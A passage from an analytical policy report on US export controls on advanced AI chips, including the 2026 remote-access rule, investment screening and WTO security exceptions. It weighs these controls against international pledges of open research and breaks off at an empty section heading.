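The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* describes remote access as the "path of least resistance" for companies that cannot obtain the hardware. Remote access was also legal before the new rule. BIS concluded in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that supplying computing power over a network is not an export, because the customer receives neither the machine nor its technology. The law firm Wiley traces this history in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* and judges that the new rule considerably narrows BIS's earlier position without overturning it.

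The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) managed this by attaching the licence to the chips instead of the rental. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to ship advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if the shipper knows that the centre will provide "a significant volume of computing power" to certain customers. These are entities that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a D:5 country. BIS will judge applications case by case.

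The rule depends on who owns the company using the chips, not on the nationality of the individual user. It covers a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese company ByteDance but not a Malaysian-owned company renting the same machines. It also doesn't stop a Chinese scientist who works for a university in Singapore from using that university's chips. A university in Beijing presumably counts as an entity headquartered in China, so the rule would apply to it as it does to a Chinese company.

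"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP. The table shows how many chips it takes to pass that limit, based on Nvidia's published speeds without sparsity.

| Chip | Operations per second (trillions) | TPP | Chips needed to pass 12 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 at 16 bits | 4,992 | 2,404 |
| H100 | 989.5 at 16 bits | 15,832 | 758 |
| B200 | 4,500 at 8 bits | 36,000 | 334 |
| B300 | 13,500 at 4 bits | 54,000 | 223 |

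The B300's score is a little misleading because BIS uses whichever number format gives the highest result. Nvidia made this chip especially fast at 4-bit arithmetic, which is more useful for answering users than for training. At 8 bits, the B300 is no faster than the B200.

The limit is low by the standards of leading developers. Running at a third of their full speed, 758 H100s would need more than sixty years to perform the 5 × 10²⁶ operations of Grok 4's training run. A laboratory could repeat a published experiment or train a small model with far less than the limit, so BIS has aimed the rule fairly well at large-scale training. A university that rents from a data centre with many Chinese customers may still have trouble, because one big tenant could use up the allowance if the operator has to count all those customers together.

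Operators cannot avoid the limit just by spreading customers over several buildings. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS adds up the chips in "linked data centers", which share resources, balance workloads and copy data between them as a single system. A Chinese developer could still rent 700 H100s from each of several unconnected centres. This would work poorly for training one large model, because the chips have to exchange data constantly, but reasonably well for running many separate experiments. Denain and Wu's estimates suggest that experiments and other research use more compute than final training runs.

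An operator that bought its chips legally may also need a licence later. If a data centre in Thailand starts with local customers and then takes on a Chinese tenant above the limit, BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer. This applies even if the operator bought the chips second-hand and had no part in the original export. A restricted chip also remains restricted inside a foreign-made server, because the usual exemption for foreign products with only a small share of American parts does not apply.

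#### Five more countries

Exporters now also need a licence to send advanced chips to most customers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) cites a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion", meaning that chips sold there may end up in China or another restricted country. The commerce secretary can add countries to the list after consulting colleagues. BIS also warns that governments tolerating evasion may face import restrictions, tighter licensing or a lower standing in the export control system.

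Companies with an American headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt from this requirement if the exporter reports the shipments. Microsoft can therefore equip its own data centre in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor has to apply for one. But Microsoft cannot rent those chips freely to Chinese companies, because the 12-million limit also applies to American operators.

#### Existing customers and social media

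Data centres that were already above the limit when BIS published the rule have 90 days from 19 November 2026, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to keep serving those customers. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster call BIS's assertions about the legality of such arrangements before the rule "contestable".

BIS made an exception for "commercial recommender systems", the software that online retailers and social media companies use to choose which products or videos to show. These systems are a form of AI and can run on the same chips as a chatbot, but BIS says they do not pose the same threat to national security. The exception depends only on how the customer uses the machines, which is hard for an operator to check. ByteDance, for example, runs one of the world's largest recommender systems and also trains language models.

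#### Factories and model weights

The rule also places stricter duties on chip factories. Designers in countries that need a licence for AI chips now have fewer ways to show that a chip is harmless. BIS says this lets the government oversee companies that want to use advanced factories in third countries.

BIS removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including the listing for model weights, so developers of private models no longer face that control. They are still subject to other export powers, which the Commerce Department used against two of Anthropic's models in June 2026.

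BIS issued the rule, but says that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and helped to write it. Johnson reports that the Commerce Department used its powers under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to skip the usual prior notice and comment. The way BIS calculates the limit could still change, and Morrison Foerster advise industry to comment on the threshold and on how BIS adds up linked centres.

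#### Data centres in the United States

A chip that stays in the United States is not exported, which leaves an odd gap in the controls. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) point out in *No Red Flags* that a Chinese company may build a data centre in the United States and use it from abroad. This would give it legal access to chips that it could not rent in the same quantity in Malaysia.

Congress may close the gap. The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act on 12 January 2026. According to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*, the bill would let BIS regulate foreigners' use of controlled items over the internet, even when nothing is shipped. Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* names two Republicans and two Democrats behind the Senate version.

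### What scientists may still share

American export law has long exempted published knowledge. In 2016 the Bureau of Industry and Security revised its definitions of "published" information and "fundamental research". Information counts as published once the public can obtain it without restrictions on its further distribution, for example in a journal, at an open conference or on a website. The export regulations then don't cover it, so an American scientist may send a published paper to anyone in China, including a colleague at a university on the Entity List.

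Research in science, engineering or mathematics counts as fundamental if people in the field ordinarily publish and share such results widely, and if the researchers have not accepted restrictions on publication for commercial or national security reasons. Most academic work on AI meets both conditions, so the researchers can discuss their results with foreign colleagues before the paper appears.

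The exclusion also covers open-weight models, since a developer who posts a model's weights for anyone to download has published them. People in the United States can download Moonshot's open-weight models, and people in China can download OpenAI's, without an American export licence. Even the AI Diffusion Rule, the most ambitious of the chip controls, did not restrict open-weight models.

An AI researcher at Stanford can explain a training method to a colleague in Beijing, send public code and write a joint paper about the results. Export controls apply when they need equipment, because the exclusion covers information and software but not hardware. Promising to publish everything does not entitle a project to import chips. The Stanford researcher may also have trouble if a company pays for the work and reserves the right to keep the results secret, because the research then no longer counts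 as fundamental.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has also relaxed its rules somewhat for technical committees, where engineers from rival companies agree on standards, such as those that let one manufacturer's phone connect to another's. Huawei and other companies on the Entity List attend, and American companies had worried that speaking in meetings might count as an illegal export. BIS's *Standards-Related Activities and the Export Administration Regulations* (2024) revised the regulations so that they would not impede legitimate standards work.

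### When a conversation counts as an export

If an American company shows a foreign engineer a confidential manufacturing process in California, American law treats the disclosure as an export to the engineer's country of citizenship or permanent residence, because the engineer can take that knowledge home. Lawyers call this a "deemed export". It can happen through a document, a factory tour or a conversation.

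A US employer generally needs a licence to share technology with a foreign engineer if it would need one to send that technology to the engineer's home country. Foreigners with permanent residence in the United States are exempt, as are refugees with protected status. A Chinese engineer with a green card can therefore work without a licence on a project that would generally require one for an equally qualified Chinese engineer on a temporary work visa.

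Deemed-export rules affect companies more than universities. A Chinese doctoral student in an American laboratory can take part in fundamental research, because the technology falls outside the regulations. She can also train a model on the laboratory's H100s, since using a chip does not ordinarily reveal how to make one. But an internship at a chip company might require a licence, because the valuable knowledge there is secret.

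BIS chose not to apply the new licence requirements of October 2022 to deemed exports. Older controls on chip technology do apply to them, so a company has to check which rule covers each piece of technology. Some employers may find it simpler to keep foreign colleagues out of a project, even when the rules would allow them to take part.

### Foreign investment in American AI companies

A foreign company that cannot import a technology might try to buy the firm that makes it. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government departments led by the Treasury, can review any deal that gives a foreign investor control of an American business, in any industry. If the committee finds a risk to national security, it can demand changes, and the president can block the deal. In 2017 President Trump stopped a Chinese-backed investment firm from buying Lattice Semiconductor,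 an American chip company.

In 2018, Congress expanded the powers of the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) to cover minority stakes in sensitive businesses, including companies with critical technologies and companies that hold sensitive personal data on more than a million people. CFIUS can review such a stake if the investor gets a board seat, access to confidential technical information or a say in important decisions about the technology. An investor who gets none of these can generally buy a small stake without review.

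The definition of critical technology used in investment screening draws on the export control lists. Some investors must notify CFIUS before investing in an American company that would need a licence to export its technology to them. This requirement clearly covers AI chip designers but may not cover developers of language models. When BIS took model weights off its list in November 2026, it also removed one reason for treating such developers as critical technology businesses.

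New construction mostly falls outside CFIUS's powers, because an investor who builds a new data centre has not bought an American business. This is partly why Chinese companies can still build data centres in the United States. The committee can, however, review some land purchases near military bases and other sensitive sites. In a February 2025 memorandum, Trump said he would seek stronger powers over new construction, and singled out AI among the technologies he wanted to protect.

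### American investment in Chinese AI companies

Screening of outbound investment is much newer. American venture capital firms have brought Chinese start-ups money, advice and introductions, and officials in Washington worried that this help was speeding up China's military technology. President Joe Biden ordered restrictions in August 2023. In June 2024 the Treasury proposed detailed rules, which Fu Cong criticised at the UN. The rules took effect on 2 January 2025.

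US investment rules cover chips, quantum technology and AI in China, including Hong Kong and Macau. Americans may not invest in a Chinese company that develops an AI system exclusively for military, government intelligence or mass surveillance use, or any AI system trained with more than 10²⁵ operations (10²⁴ if the training data are mainly biological sequences). If a system falls outside these bans but was trained with more than 10²³ operations, Americans may invest in its developer but must notify the Treasury. They must also notify it of investments in developers of some systems for cybersecurity or controlling robots, regardless of how much computation was used in training.

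The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its December 2024 language model, DeepSeek-V3, uses 37 billion parameters at a time and that it trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active parameter for each token, so DeepSeek-V3 took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the threshold for prohibiting American investment. On that figure alone, an American fund could have invested in DeepSeek as long as it told the Treasury. But training runs are growing so fast that few leading companies can stay below the threshold for long.

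Investors may still buy publicly traded shares, with some conditions. When the Treasury first consulted on the rules in 2023, it said it did not intend to cover research collaborations between universities, ordinary sales of goods or the licensing of intellectual property. Researchers at an American university can therefore write papers with colleagues at a Chinese one, but the American university's endowment may have to refuse a private stake in a start-up that comes out of the work.

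These rules rested on a presidential order, which a later president could have withdrawn. Congress gave them a firmer basis in the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act, which became law in December 2025 as part of the annual defence bill. The act extends the rules to supercomputing and hypersonic systems, such as missiles, and adds Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela under Nicolás Maduro to the countries covered. The Treasury has 450 days, until about mid-March 2027, to write new regulations, and the existing ones apply in the meantime.

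### Screening in the European Union

The European Union leaves the final decision on a foreign investment to the member state concerned. Under a 2019 regulation, governments tell one another and the European Commission about investments they are screening. Other governments can comment and the Commission can issue an opinion, but neither can veto a deal. The regulation lists AI and semiconductors among the technologies a government may consider when it judges the risk. It does not require governments to screen investments, although nearly all now have a screening law.

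In December 2025, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed on a revised regulation that will require every member state to screen foreign investments in a minimum list of sensitive areas, including AI, semiconductors, quantum technology and military goods. The revision also covers investments that a foreign company makes through a subsidiary inside the EU, which the 2019 regulation largely did not cover. Member states have 18 months to prepare after the revision enters into force, so the 2019 regulation still applies in December 2026.

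Europe has no equivalent of the American ban on investing in Chinese AI companies. In January 2025 the Commission recommended that member states review their companies' investments abroad in chips, AI and quantum technology, going back to 2021. The recommendation is not binding, and few member states have a law that would let them stop such an investment.

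## Why are the two said to conflict, and where does the argument hold?

Chinese officials argue that the United States cannot support open research and also keep AI chips from Chinese laboratories. The argument holds up well under the wording of China's own 2023 initiative, but the United States never accepted that text. In most of the texts it did accept, governments only encourage cooperation, and a government can encourage cooperation without allowing every form of it. American officials have more trouble reconciling the export controls with two passages in the 2024 UN resolutions, one on non-discriminatory business and one on helping developing countries to use compute.

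### The argument step by step

Critics of the controls rarely set the argument out in full. It runs roughly like this:

1. Frontier AI research needs large amounts of compute.
2. Chip controls deny compute to organisations because of the country where they, or their parent companies, have their headquarters.
3. A government that makes an openness pledge rejects barriers of that kind.
4. Therefore a government cannot keep both an openness pledge and chip controls.

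Chinese officials came close to this on 17 November 2026, the day after BIS released its rule on remote access. Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) reports that Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, accused the United States of overstretching national security and interfering in scientific cooperation between China and other countries. He also called the rule "long-arm jurisdiction", China's usual term for applying American law abroad. Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted.

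*World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* summarises a broader version of the argument, made by the Zhongjiao Open Source Innovation Research Institute, a Chinese body. The institute contrasts a Chinese path of open models and equal membership with an American path of export controls and exclusive groups. Its complaint that Washington keeps the weights of the most powerful models under strict export control is out of date, because BIS never enforced that control and removed it in November. Even the institute does not believe that the controls rule out open science altogether, since it thinks the two sides could still cooperate on climate and public health research.

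The claim that frontier research needs compute is hard to dispute. The controls also sort customers by country, although BIS can grant a licence. Most of the disagreement is about what governments rejected when they made their pledges.

### Do the pledges cover only knowledge?

An American official could reply that the pledges and the controls deal with different things. Researchers exchange knowledge, such as papers, methods and code. US export law does not restrict published knowledge, and the chip controls apply to goods. On this view, a government can keep all its pledges about research even if it blocks all chip exports.

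But many researchers rent computing by the hour instead of buying chips, and BIS long treated such rentals as something other than an export. Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* that a company could let foreigners run commercial software on an American server, as long as they could not download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

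The November rule still controls goods, but its purpose is to limit an activity. The Bureau of Industry and Security writes that the restrictions will "undermine the ability of companies headquartered in countries of concern" to train advanced models with American chips. Training models is also a large part of AI researchers' work.

Governments' pledges also went beyond sharing knowledge. In resolution 78/265, which the United States drafted, they spoke of helping developing countries use compute, and in New Delhi they endorsed shared research infrastructure. China calls itself a developing country, though American officials have long objected to that label. The distinction between knowledge and goods therefore protects the exchange of papers quite well, but it doesn't resolve a complaint about rented compute.

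### Who decides what security requires?

The pledges also allow for security concerns. Resolution 78/311 excludes military AI, and Xi asked governments to guard against AI's dangers. An American official can argue that they are consistent with the controls, since BIS links the controls to weapons and espionage.

But if each government decides for itself what its security requires, a pledge of openness only commits it to stay open until it changes its mind. The pledges contain no test for whether a security need is genuine, but international trade law, which binds both the United States and China, has something like one.

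#### The exception in Article XXI

The main treaty on trade in goods is the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which the World Trade Organization (WTO) administers. Under Article I, a member that gives an advantage to exports bound for one country must give the same advantage to like exports bound for every other member. Article XI prohibits most export restrictions other than taxes. A rule that lets Nvidia ship freely to Tokyo but not to Shenzhen is hard to reconcile with either article, so the United States needs an exception.

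Article XXI provides one. A member may take any action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests, in three situations:

- The action relates to nuclear materials.
- The action relates to trade in arms, or to trade in other goods for the purpose of supplying a military establishment.
- The member takes the action in time of war or another emergency in international relations.

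Lawyers have argued for decades about how much the words "which it considers" leave to a government's own judgment. The government can clearly judge whether its action is necessary. If it can also judge whether there is an emergency, or whether a shipment supplies an army, then the exception is "self-judging" and an outside court has almost nothing to decide.

#### Russia – Traffic in Transit

No WTO panel ruled on the national security exception until April 2019. After the 2014 crisis, Russia restricted goods crossing its territory from Ukraine. The WTO's *Russia – Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit* (2019) records that from 1 January 2016, Ukrainian goods bound for Kazakhstan could no longer cross the border between Ukraine and Russia by road or rail. Ukraine complained that Russia had broken its duties to allow freedom of transit and publish its trade rules. According to the law firm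 Mayer Brown (2019), Russia answered that the exception was "totally self-judging" and that the panel had no jurisdiction.

The panel disagreed. In a passage that *The Russia – Traffic in Transit Panel Report* (2019) reproduces, it held that the emergency clause "is not totally 'self-judging' in the manner asserted by Russia". It then divided the work between governments and panels:

1. A panel decides whether there was a war or other emergency. Armed conflict counts, as does severe tension or crisis, but ordinary political and economic disagreement does not.
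2. A panel also decides whether the government acted during that emergency.
3. The government defines its own essential security interests, but it must do so in good faith and describe them clearly enough to show that they are real. The further the situation is from armed conflict, the more it has to explain.
4. The government judges what is necessary, provided that its measures have some plausible connection with the emergency.

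Russia lost the argument about jurisdiction but won the case because its relations with Ukraine had clearly become an emergency. Herbert Smith Freehills' *Landmark ruling on the WTO national security exception* notes that the United States and Saudi Arabia were relying on the self-judging reading in their own disputes, and suggests that they might need to reconsider.

Later panels used the same approach with different results. In 2020 a panel accepted that Saudi Arabia's break with Qatar was an emergency, but found no connection between it and the Saudi failure to prosecute a company pirating Qatari broadcasts. In December 2022 panels ruled against the United States over its steel and aluminium tariffs and its rule that goods from Hong Kong be labelled "China". The panels did not find a situation grave enough to count as an emergency in either case.

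#### China's complaint over the 2022 chip rules

China filed its case against the chip controls on 12 December 2022, three days after the steel rulings. The Office of the US Trade Representative lists the dispute, DS615, as pending in *Measures on Certain Semiconductor and other Products, and Related Services and Technologies*. China relied on the GATT's rules on equal treatment and publication, among others, and on the WTO agreements covering services, investment measures and intellectual property. Kanth (2022), in *China initiates dispute at WTO over US sanctions in CHIPS Act*, reports that China accused Washington of "over-generalizing" national security, much the same complaint Xi made in Shanghai.

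China's filing was a request for consultations, the first step in a WTO dispute. If talks fail, China can ask for a panel, but no panel has ruled on the chip controls. The United States holds that a panel could not rule on them. In TechNode's *China seeks shelter from WTO against US chip sanctions* (2022), USTR spokesperson Adam Hodge says the WTO is "not the appropriate forum" for national security. When Taiwan asked to join the talks in January 2023, citing its large semiconductor industry, USTR reserved its view that WTO rules put national security issues beyond review.

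The American position has some merit. Few governments would let three trade specialists in Geneva decide whether a weapon threatens them, and the negotiators presumably included the words "which it considers" for a reason. Trade and security have also never been fully separate. *Separating the Political from the Economic* (2021) quotes the economist Thomas Schelling's 1971 remark that "trade policy is national security policy". But if each government could decide entirely for itself when the exception applies, there would have been little point in listing three situations in which a government may use it.

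If a panel applied the 2019 approach to the chip controls, the United States would probably have a strong case that the controls are connected to the danger. The Bureau of Industry and Security says that advanced models could help a state develop weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyber-espionage, and limiting the compute for training such models could plausibly slow such efforts. The bureau's exemption for shopping and video recommendations also supports the case, since it shows some effort to separate commercial uses from dangerous ones.

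Other reasons the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has given are harder to defend. It lists "algorithmic theft" beside weapons of mass destruction. When it relaxed its policy on some chips in January 2026, it said the change was necessary to secure "the national security benefits of U.S. leadership" in AI. China's charge of overstretching is strongest here, because if staying ahead in an industry is itself a security interest, a government could justify almost any barrier in any important industry.

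The United States would find it hardest to prove an emergency. American and Chinese officials treat each other's countries as military rivals, but their presidents met amicably in Shenzhen on the day the remote-access rule took effect. The exception for military supplies requires no emergency, but it depends on the purpose of the trade, whereas BIS is worried about what models are "capable of supporting". A chip that a Chinese company buys to run a shopping assistant does not obviously supply an army. American officials would answer that the Chinese government encourages civilian companies to share technology with its armed forces, so the purpose of a sale can change after delivery.

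Even a clear ruling for China would have little practical effect. The WTO's Appellate Body has been unable to hear cases since December 2019 because the United States has blocked the appointment of new members. A government that loses before a panel can appeal to this empty body, which prevents the ruling from becoming binding. The United States did this after the steel and Hong Kong decisions. For now, the United States judges its own security needs in practice, whatever the better reading of Article XXI is. The panel's approach is still useful to critics, who can ask what interest a control protects, whether the government has described that interest honestly, and whether the control plausibly serves it.

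### Is a state bound by texts it never signed?

The United States can also say that a government has to keep only the promises it made. It did not write China's 2023 initiative, sign the Paris statement or join the BRICS leaders in Rio. Brazil and Indonesia, both BRICS members, endorsed every country's right to develop AI research capacity, and BIS has since required most buyers in both countries to apply for licences. Their governments may not welcome this requirement, but it breaks no American promise to BRICS.

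This reply is legally correct. A government can sometimes bind itself by a public declaration, as the International Court of Justice held in 1974 after France announced an end to its atmospheric nuclear tests, but the court required an intention to be bound. The governments behind the AI pledges mostly disclaimed that intention, and APEC's leaders did so explicitly in Shenzhen.

It is less convincing as a political defence, because the United States joined the consensus on resolution 78/311. Paragraph 6 is only a recommendation, but American diplomats knew when they accepted it that their government was already licensing chip exports by destination. They could have recorded a reservation or asked for the phrase "mutually agreed terms", which appears in their own resolution.

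The charge of inconsistency applies more strongly to some American partners. The Netherlands restricts exports of ASML's machines to China, and in December 2022 the United States was pressing both the Dutch and the Japanese to match its rules, according to TechNode. The Dutch government also endorsed the Paris statement, which calls for AI that is "open" and "inclusive". This makes the Netherlands a clearer example than the United States of a government with both a signed summit pledge and a chip control, although "open" is vague enough for the Dutch to argue that the two are compatible.

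Chinese spokespeople seem to have noticed that relying on texts the United States did not sign weakens their case. In the statements reported on 17 November, neither spokesperson mentioned a UN resolution or a summit declaration. Guo said that the rule ran counter to "common understandings reached by the two sides", according to Xinhua, and the commerce ministry cited a consensus between the two presidents. A bilateral promise would be a much better basis for the accusation. But neither spokesperson said what the presidents had agreed about chips, and the White House's account of their September agreement concerned a channel on AI safety.

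### How narrow are the controls?

Defenders of the controls can argue that the controls are too narrow to harm research much. A Chinese customer can still rent hundreds of advanced chips abroad, and the rental requires no licence. Scientists can publish what they like, and companies can run their recommender systems. If the pledges are meant to keep science moving, a limit that affects only large-scale computing might be a tolerable exception.

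The controls have expanded over time, however. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began in 2022 with shipments to China and a year later added Chinese-owned buyers anywhere in the world, as it reminded exporters in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). It then claimed authority over more foreign-made products in its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), and has now extended the controls to rentals.

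Morrison Foerster describes this as a steady expansion "in fits and starts", which is fair. Washington dropped the worldwide licensing scheme of January 2025 after protests from industry and allies, and a year later BIS became more willing to let some powerful chips into China. The controls have still spread to more kinds of user and more places, because when Chinese developers find a lawful way around a control, BIS treats it as a gap to close. This is likely to happen again. BIS called the remote-access rule "a logical extension of existing controls", and the same logic would apply to Chinese-owned data centres in the United States, or to a developer that rents from several unconnected centres at once.

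If the United States keeps adding export controls on AI chips, at some point it will have stopped encouraging research. Whether it has reached that point depends on what researchers have actually lost. The size of the loss matters less for paragraph 6 of resolution 78/311, because even a small barrier can be discriminatory.

### Three users in Malaysia

Malaysia is a good example of how uneven the result can be, because its data centres serve many Chinese customers and it is one of the five countries BIS added in November. Suppose a research group at a Chinese university wants to rent 64 Nvidia H100s in a Malaysian-owned data centre there, a Chinese company wants to rent 5,000, and a Malaysian university wants to buy a few H100 servers of its own. Assume that the data centre's chips arrived before the new rule and that none of the work is military.

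| User | Combined TPP | Is a licence needed? | Pledge most at odds with a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese university group renting 64 chips | 1 million | No, if the centre stays within the 12 million limit | Resolution 78/311, paragraphs 5 and 6 |
| Chinese company renting 5,000 chips | 79 million | Yes, and the data centre must apply | Resolution 78/311, paragraph 6 |
| Malaysian university buying its own chips | Any amount | Yes, for each purchase | Resolution 78/265, on compute for developing countries |

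#### The Chinese university group

Sixty-four H100s are about a twelfth of the limit, so the rental does not by itself require a licence. At a third of their full speed, they would take about five years to repeat DeepSeek-V3's training, but they are plenty for testing a new method on small models.

The group may have trouble because of the centre's other Chinese customers. If BIS counts all of a centre's Chinese customers together, and the others already rent 694 H100s, the group's 64 would put the centre just over the limit. The operator might turn the group away rather than apply for a licence or drop a bigger client. The researchers would then lose their chips because of where their university is, even though no US official had refused a request.

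A refusal goes against the spirit of paragraph 5 of resolution 78/311, on research cooperation, but it is hard to call it a breach because the paragraph only uses the word "encourage". The group has a stronger complaint under paragraph 6, since a Japanese university could rent the same machines without worrying about the limit.

#### The Chinese company

Five thousand H100s are more than six times the limit. They could repeat DeepSeek-V3's training in a little over three weeks, which is the kind of work BIS wants to control. The data centre's owner or operator, not the company, needs the licence, because it is putting chips already in Malaysia to a new use. If the centre had to import the chips first, the exporter would need a licence too. BIS would judge the application case by case. If the company used the chips only to recommend videos, the remote-access limit would not apply.

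Buying the chips would be harder than renting them, at least on paper. Under the January 2026 policy, the Bureau of Industry and Security presumes it will refuse Chinese-owned buyers outside China, even for chips it would consider case by case for delivery to China. The H100 is weak enough to qualify for case-by-case review. The company might therefore have a better chance of importing H100s to Shanghai than of owning them in Malaysia, even though the rules are meant to keep compute away from China.

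The clearest objection to a refusal here is in China's 2023 initiative, but among the texts that Washington accepted, paragraph 6 is again the best basis for a complaint. Renting the same 5,000 chips to a company from Tokyo would not require the centre to get a licence, so the difference in treatment depends on the customer's home country. The United States would respond that the paragraph does not cover chips, and that a cluster of this size has military uses whatever the customer says.

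#### The Malaysian university

The Malaysian university needs a licence for even one server with eight H100s, while the Chinese group can rent 64 chips without a licence. BIS fears that chips sold in Malaysia will end up in China, and it applies that suspicion to every buyer without an American headquarters or parent company.

This university would have fared better under the abandoned Diffusion Rule. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes that rule as an attempt to keep advanced AI from malicious actors while supplying buyers who accepted security conditions. The rule's exception for small purchases would easily have covered the university's servers, but BIS seems to have removed the exception along with most of the rule.

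A refusal would conflict with the resolution that the United States drafted, in which governments undertook to help developing countries use compute. Washington could reply that the university may still rent chips freely from a data centre in Malaysia and that BIS may well approve the purchase, but it could not argue that China drafted the resolution, that the resolution covered only knowledge, or that the buyer was a rival. If BIS approves such applications quickly, the control and the pledge can coexist in this case. If it leaves them pending for months, a university with no connection to China will have gone without its own machines because of what other buyers in its country might do.

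## How do the main powers defend their positions, and does their practice match?

In November 2026, American officials disagreed publicly about what the export controls are for. BIS's decision on whether to let a Malaysian university buy its own servers will depend on what they think that purpose is. Most other governments, including China's, also praise open research while withholding some technology for security reasons.

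A fair comparison must apply the same tests to every power. One is whether a restriction addresses the danger the government names without affecting much else. Another is whether the government keeps the restriction when offered a trade deal. The second test is cruder, because a government may reasonably give up one protection to gain a bigger one. But if officials repeatedly lift a control to win tariff concessions, they probably never thought it vital.

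### The American case for withholding chips

Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, made the strategic case in a September 2022 speech, three weeks before the first chip controls. The United States had previously aimed to stay a couple of generations ahead of its rivals, but Sullivan argued that with technologies as fundamental as advanced chips, it now had to "maintain as large of a lead as possible".

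Part of this case is military. A capable model can find weaknesses in software, sort through surveillance data and help engineers design weapons, and a Chinese company that trained one could hardly refuse to share it with the army. Washington can do little about the ideas behind such a model, which are mostly public, or about China's many good engineers. But only a few companies make the chips, and they all depend on American technology, so controls on chips can work.

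The strategic argument is broader and more contentious. A country with more compute can train better models, run more copies of them and use them to speed up its next round of AI research, so a small lead might grow. On this view, a shipment can harm the United States even if no military uses the chips, and there is little point in looking for military buyers one by one.

Supporters of denying chips to China also doubt that Chinese companies would respect conditions attached to a sale. In February 2026 The CyberWire described reports that DeepSeek had trained a model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which US rules bar from China. Chris McGuire, who worked on the National Security Council under Biden, concluded that Washington "cannot expect that they will comply" with a ban on military use either. This is a good argument against conditional sales, although the same reports suggest that chips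 get through outright bans too.

### The American case for selling them

The rival camp also wants the United States to stay ahead. In July 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government should sell China enough chips to get its developers "addicted to the American technology stack".

He had software in mind. Most AI developers program Nvidia's chips with CUDA, the company's own programming system, and moving to Huawei's chips means rewriting and retesting much of that work. While Chinese developers stay with Nvidia, they improve tools that everyone else uses, and their purchases help fund Nvidia's research. If Washington cuts them off, they have to make Huawei's chips work, and Huawei could then offer the rest of the world a complete alternative. According to The CyberWire, the administration also defended sales of Nvidia's H200 as vital for American jobs and manufacturing.

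This argument has two weak points. It works only if the Chinese government allows its companies to become dependent, and Beijing has discouraged them from buying Nvidia's chips. The alternatives are also scarcer than the argument implies. Huawei's output is still so far behind Nvidia's that, for some time, many of the chips Nvidia sold in China would add to Chinese compute instead of replacing Huawei's chips.

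Selling the chips would make the market more open, but the argument for doing so has little to do with the openness pledges. Its supporters want foreign laboratories to depend on American suppliers, which is close to what China's 2023 initiative condemned as technological monopoly. Neither supporters nor opponents of sales in Washington argue that Chinese scientists should have chips because science ought to be open.

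### Treasury against Commerce

For about a year, the Commerce Department tended to avoid confronting China. Curi and Caputo (2026) found in *Inside Bessent's Situation Room confrontation with Lutnick over China chip security* that the department had added no companies to its Entity List in more than a year. Their sources said that Lutnick had blocked action against Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out Nvidia chips, because he feared escalating the trade war with China.

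Megaspeed has reportedly bought more than $4 billion of Nvidia's advanced chips, according to Catalini and Rugaber in *NVIDIA SCANDAL SPARKS TRUMP CABINET SPLIT*. BIS began investigating the company in 2024 and later passed the case to the Justice Department. Megaspeed says it complies with all applicable laws, and in December 2025 it said there was "no evidence" that it had shipped chips illegally to China.

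According to Curi and Caputo's sources, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent asked Lutnick why Megaspeed was not on the list during a White House Situation Room meeting on 5 November, two days after the midterm elections, and Lutnick promised to look into it. The Commerce Department said the conversation never happened. But on 13 November, Bessent complained on television that the Treasury, the State and Defense departments and the US trade representative had wanted the listing for months, adding that "Commerce has the pen."

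By then Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, the best-known advocate of selling chips to China, had resigned over reports of an affair with a woman at Megaspeed. American intelligence reportedly suspects her of spying. China denies the allegation. Kate Koren, a former Commerce official, told Reuters that the reports put Huang's argument into question and that "the pendulum is swinging in the other direction" (AsiaOne).

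BIS released the remote-access rule on 16 November, three days after Bessent's interview. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, called it the first policy response to the scandal. BIS made an unusual effort to credit the Treasury and the National Security Council for the rule, and Reuters reported that the wording fuelled talk of a dispute.

A week later the Commerce Department did put Megaspeed on the Entity List (Revell, 2026, *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal*), along with six other companies (Pereira, *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban*). Koren expected the rule to affect China much more than any single listing, and the scope of the two measures supports her. If one company loses its supplies, a competitor can take over its customers, whereas the rule applies to every data centre with enough Chinese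 tenants.

President Trump did not settle the argument. He described one side as friendly to China, said the other "wants to have a blowup with China", and called both views acceptable. At the Shenzhen summit he appeared to distinguish limits on the most advanced chips from continued sales of weaker ones, according to China Money Network. If he holds to that distinction, Commerce can keep licensing chips like the H200 while the Treasury's rule restricts large rentals abroad.

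### Do the American controls fit their stated purpose?

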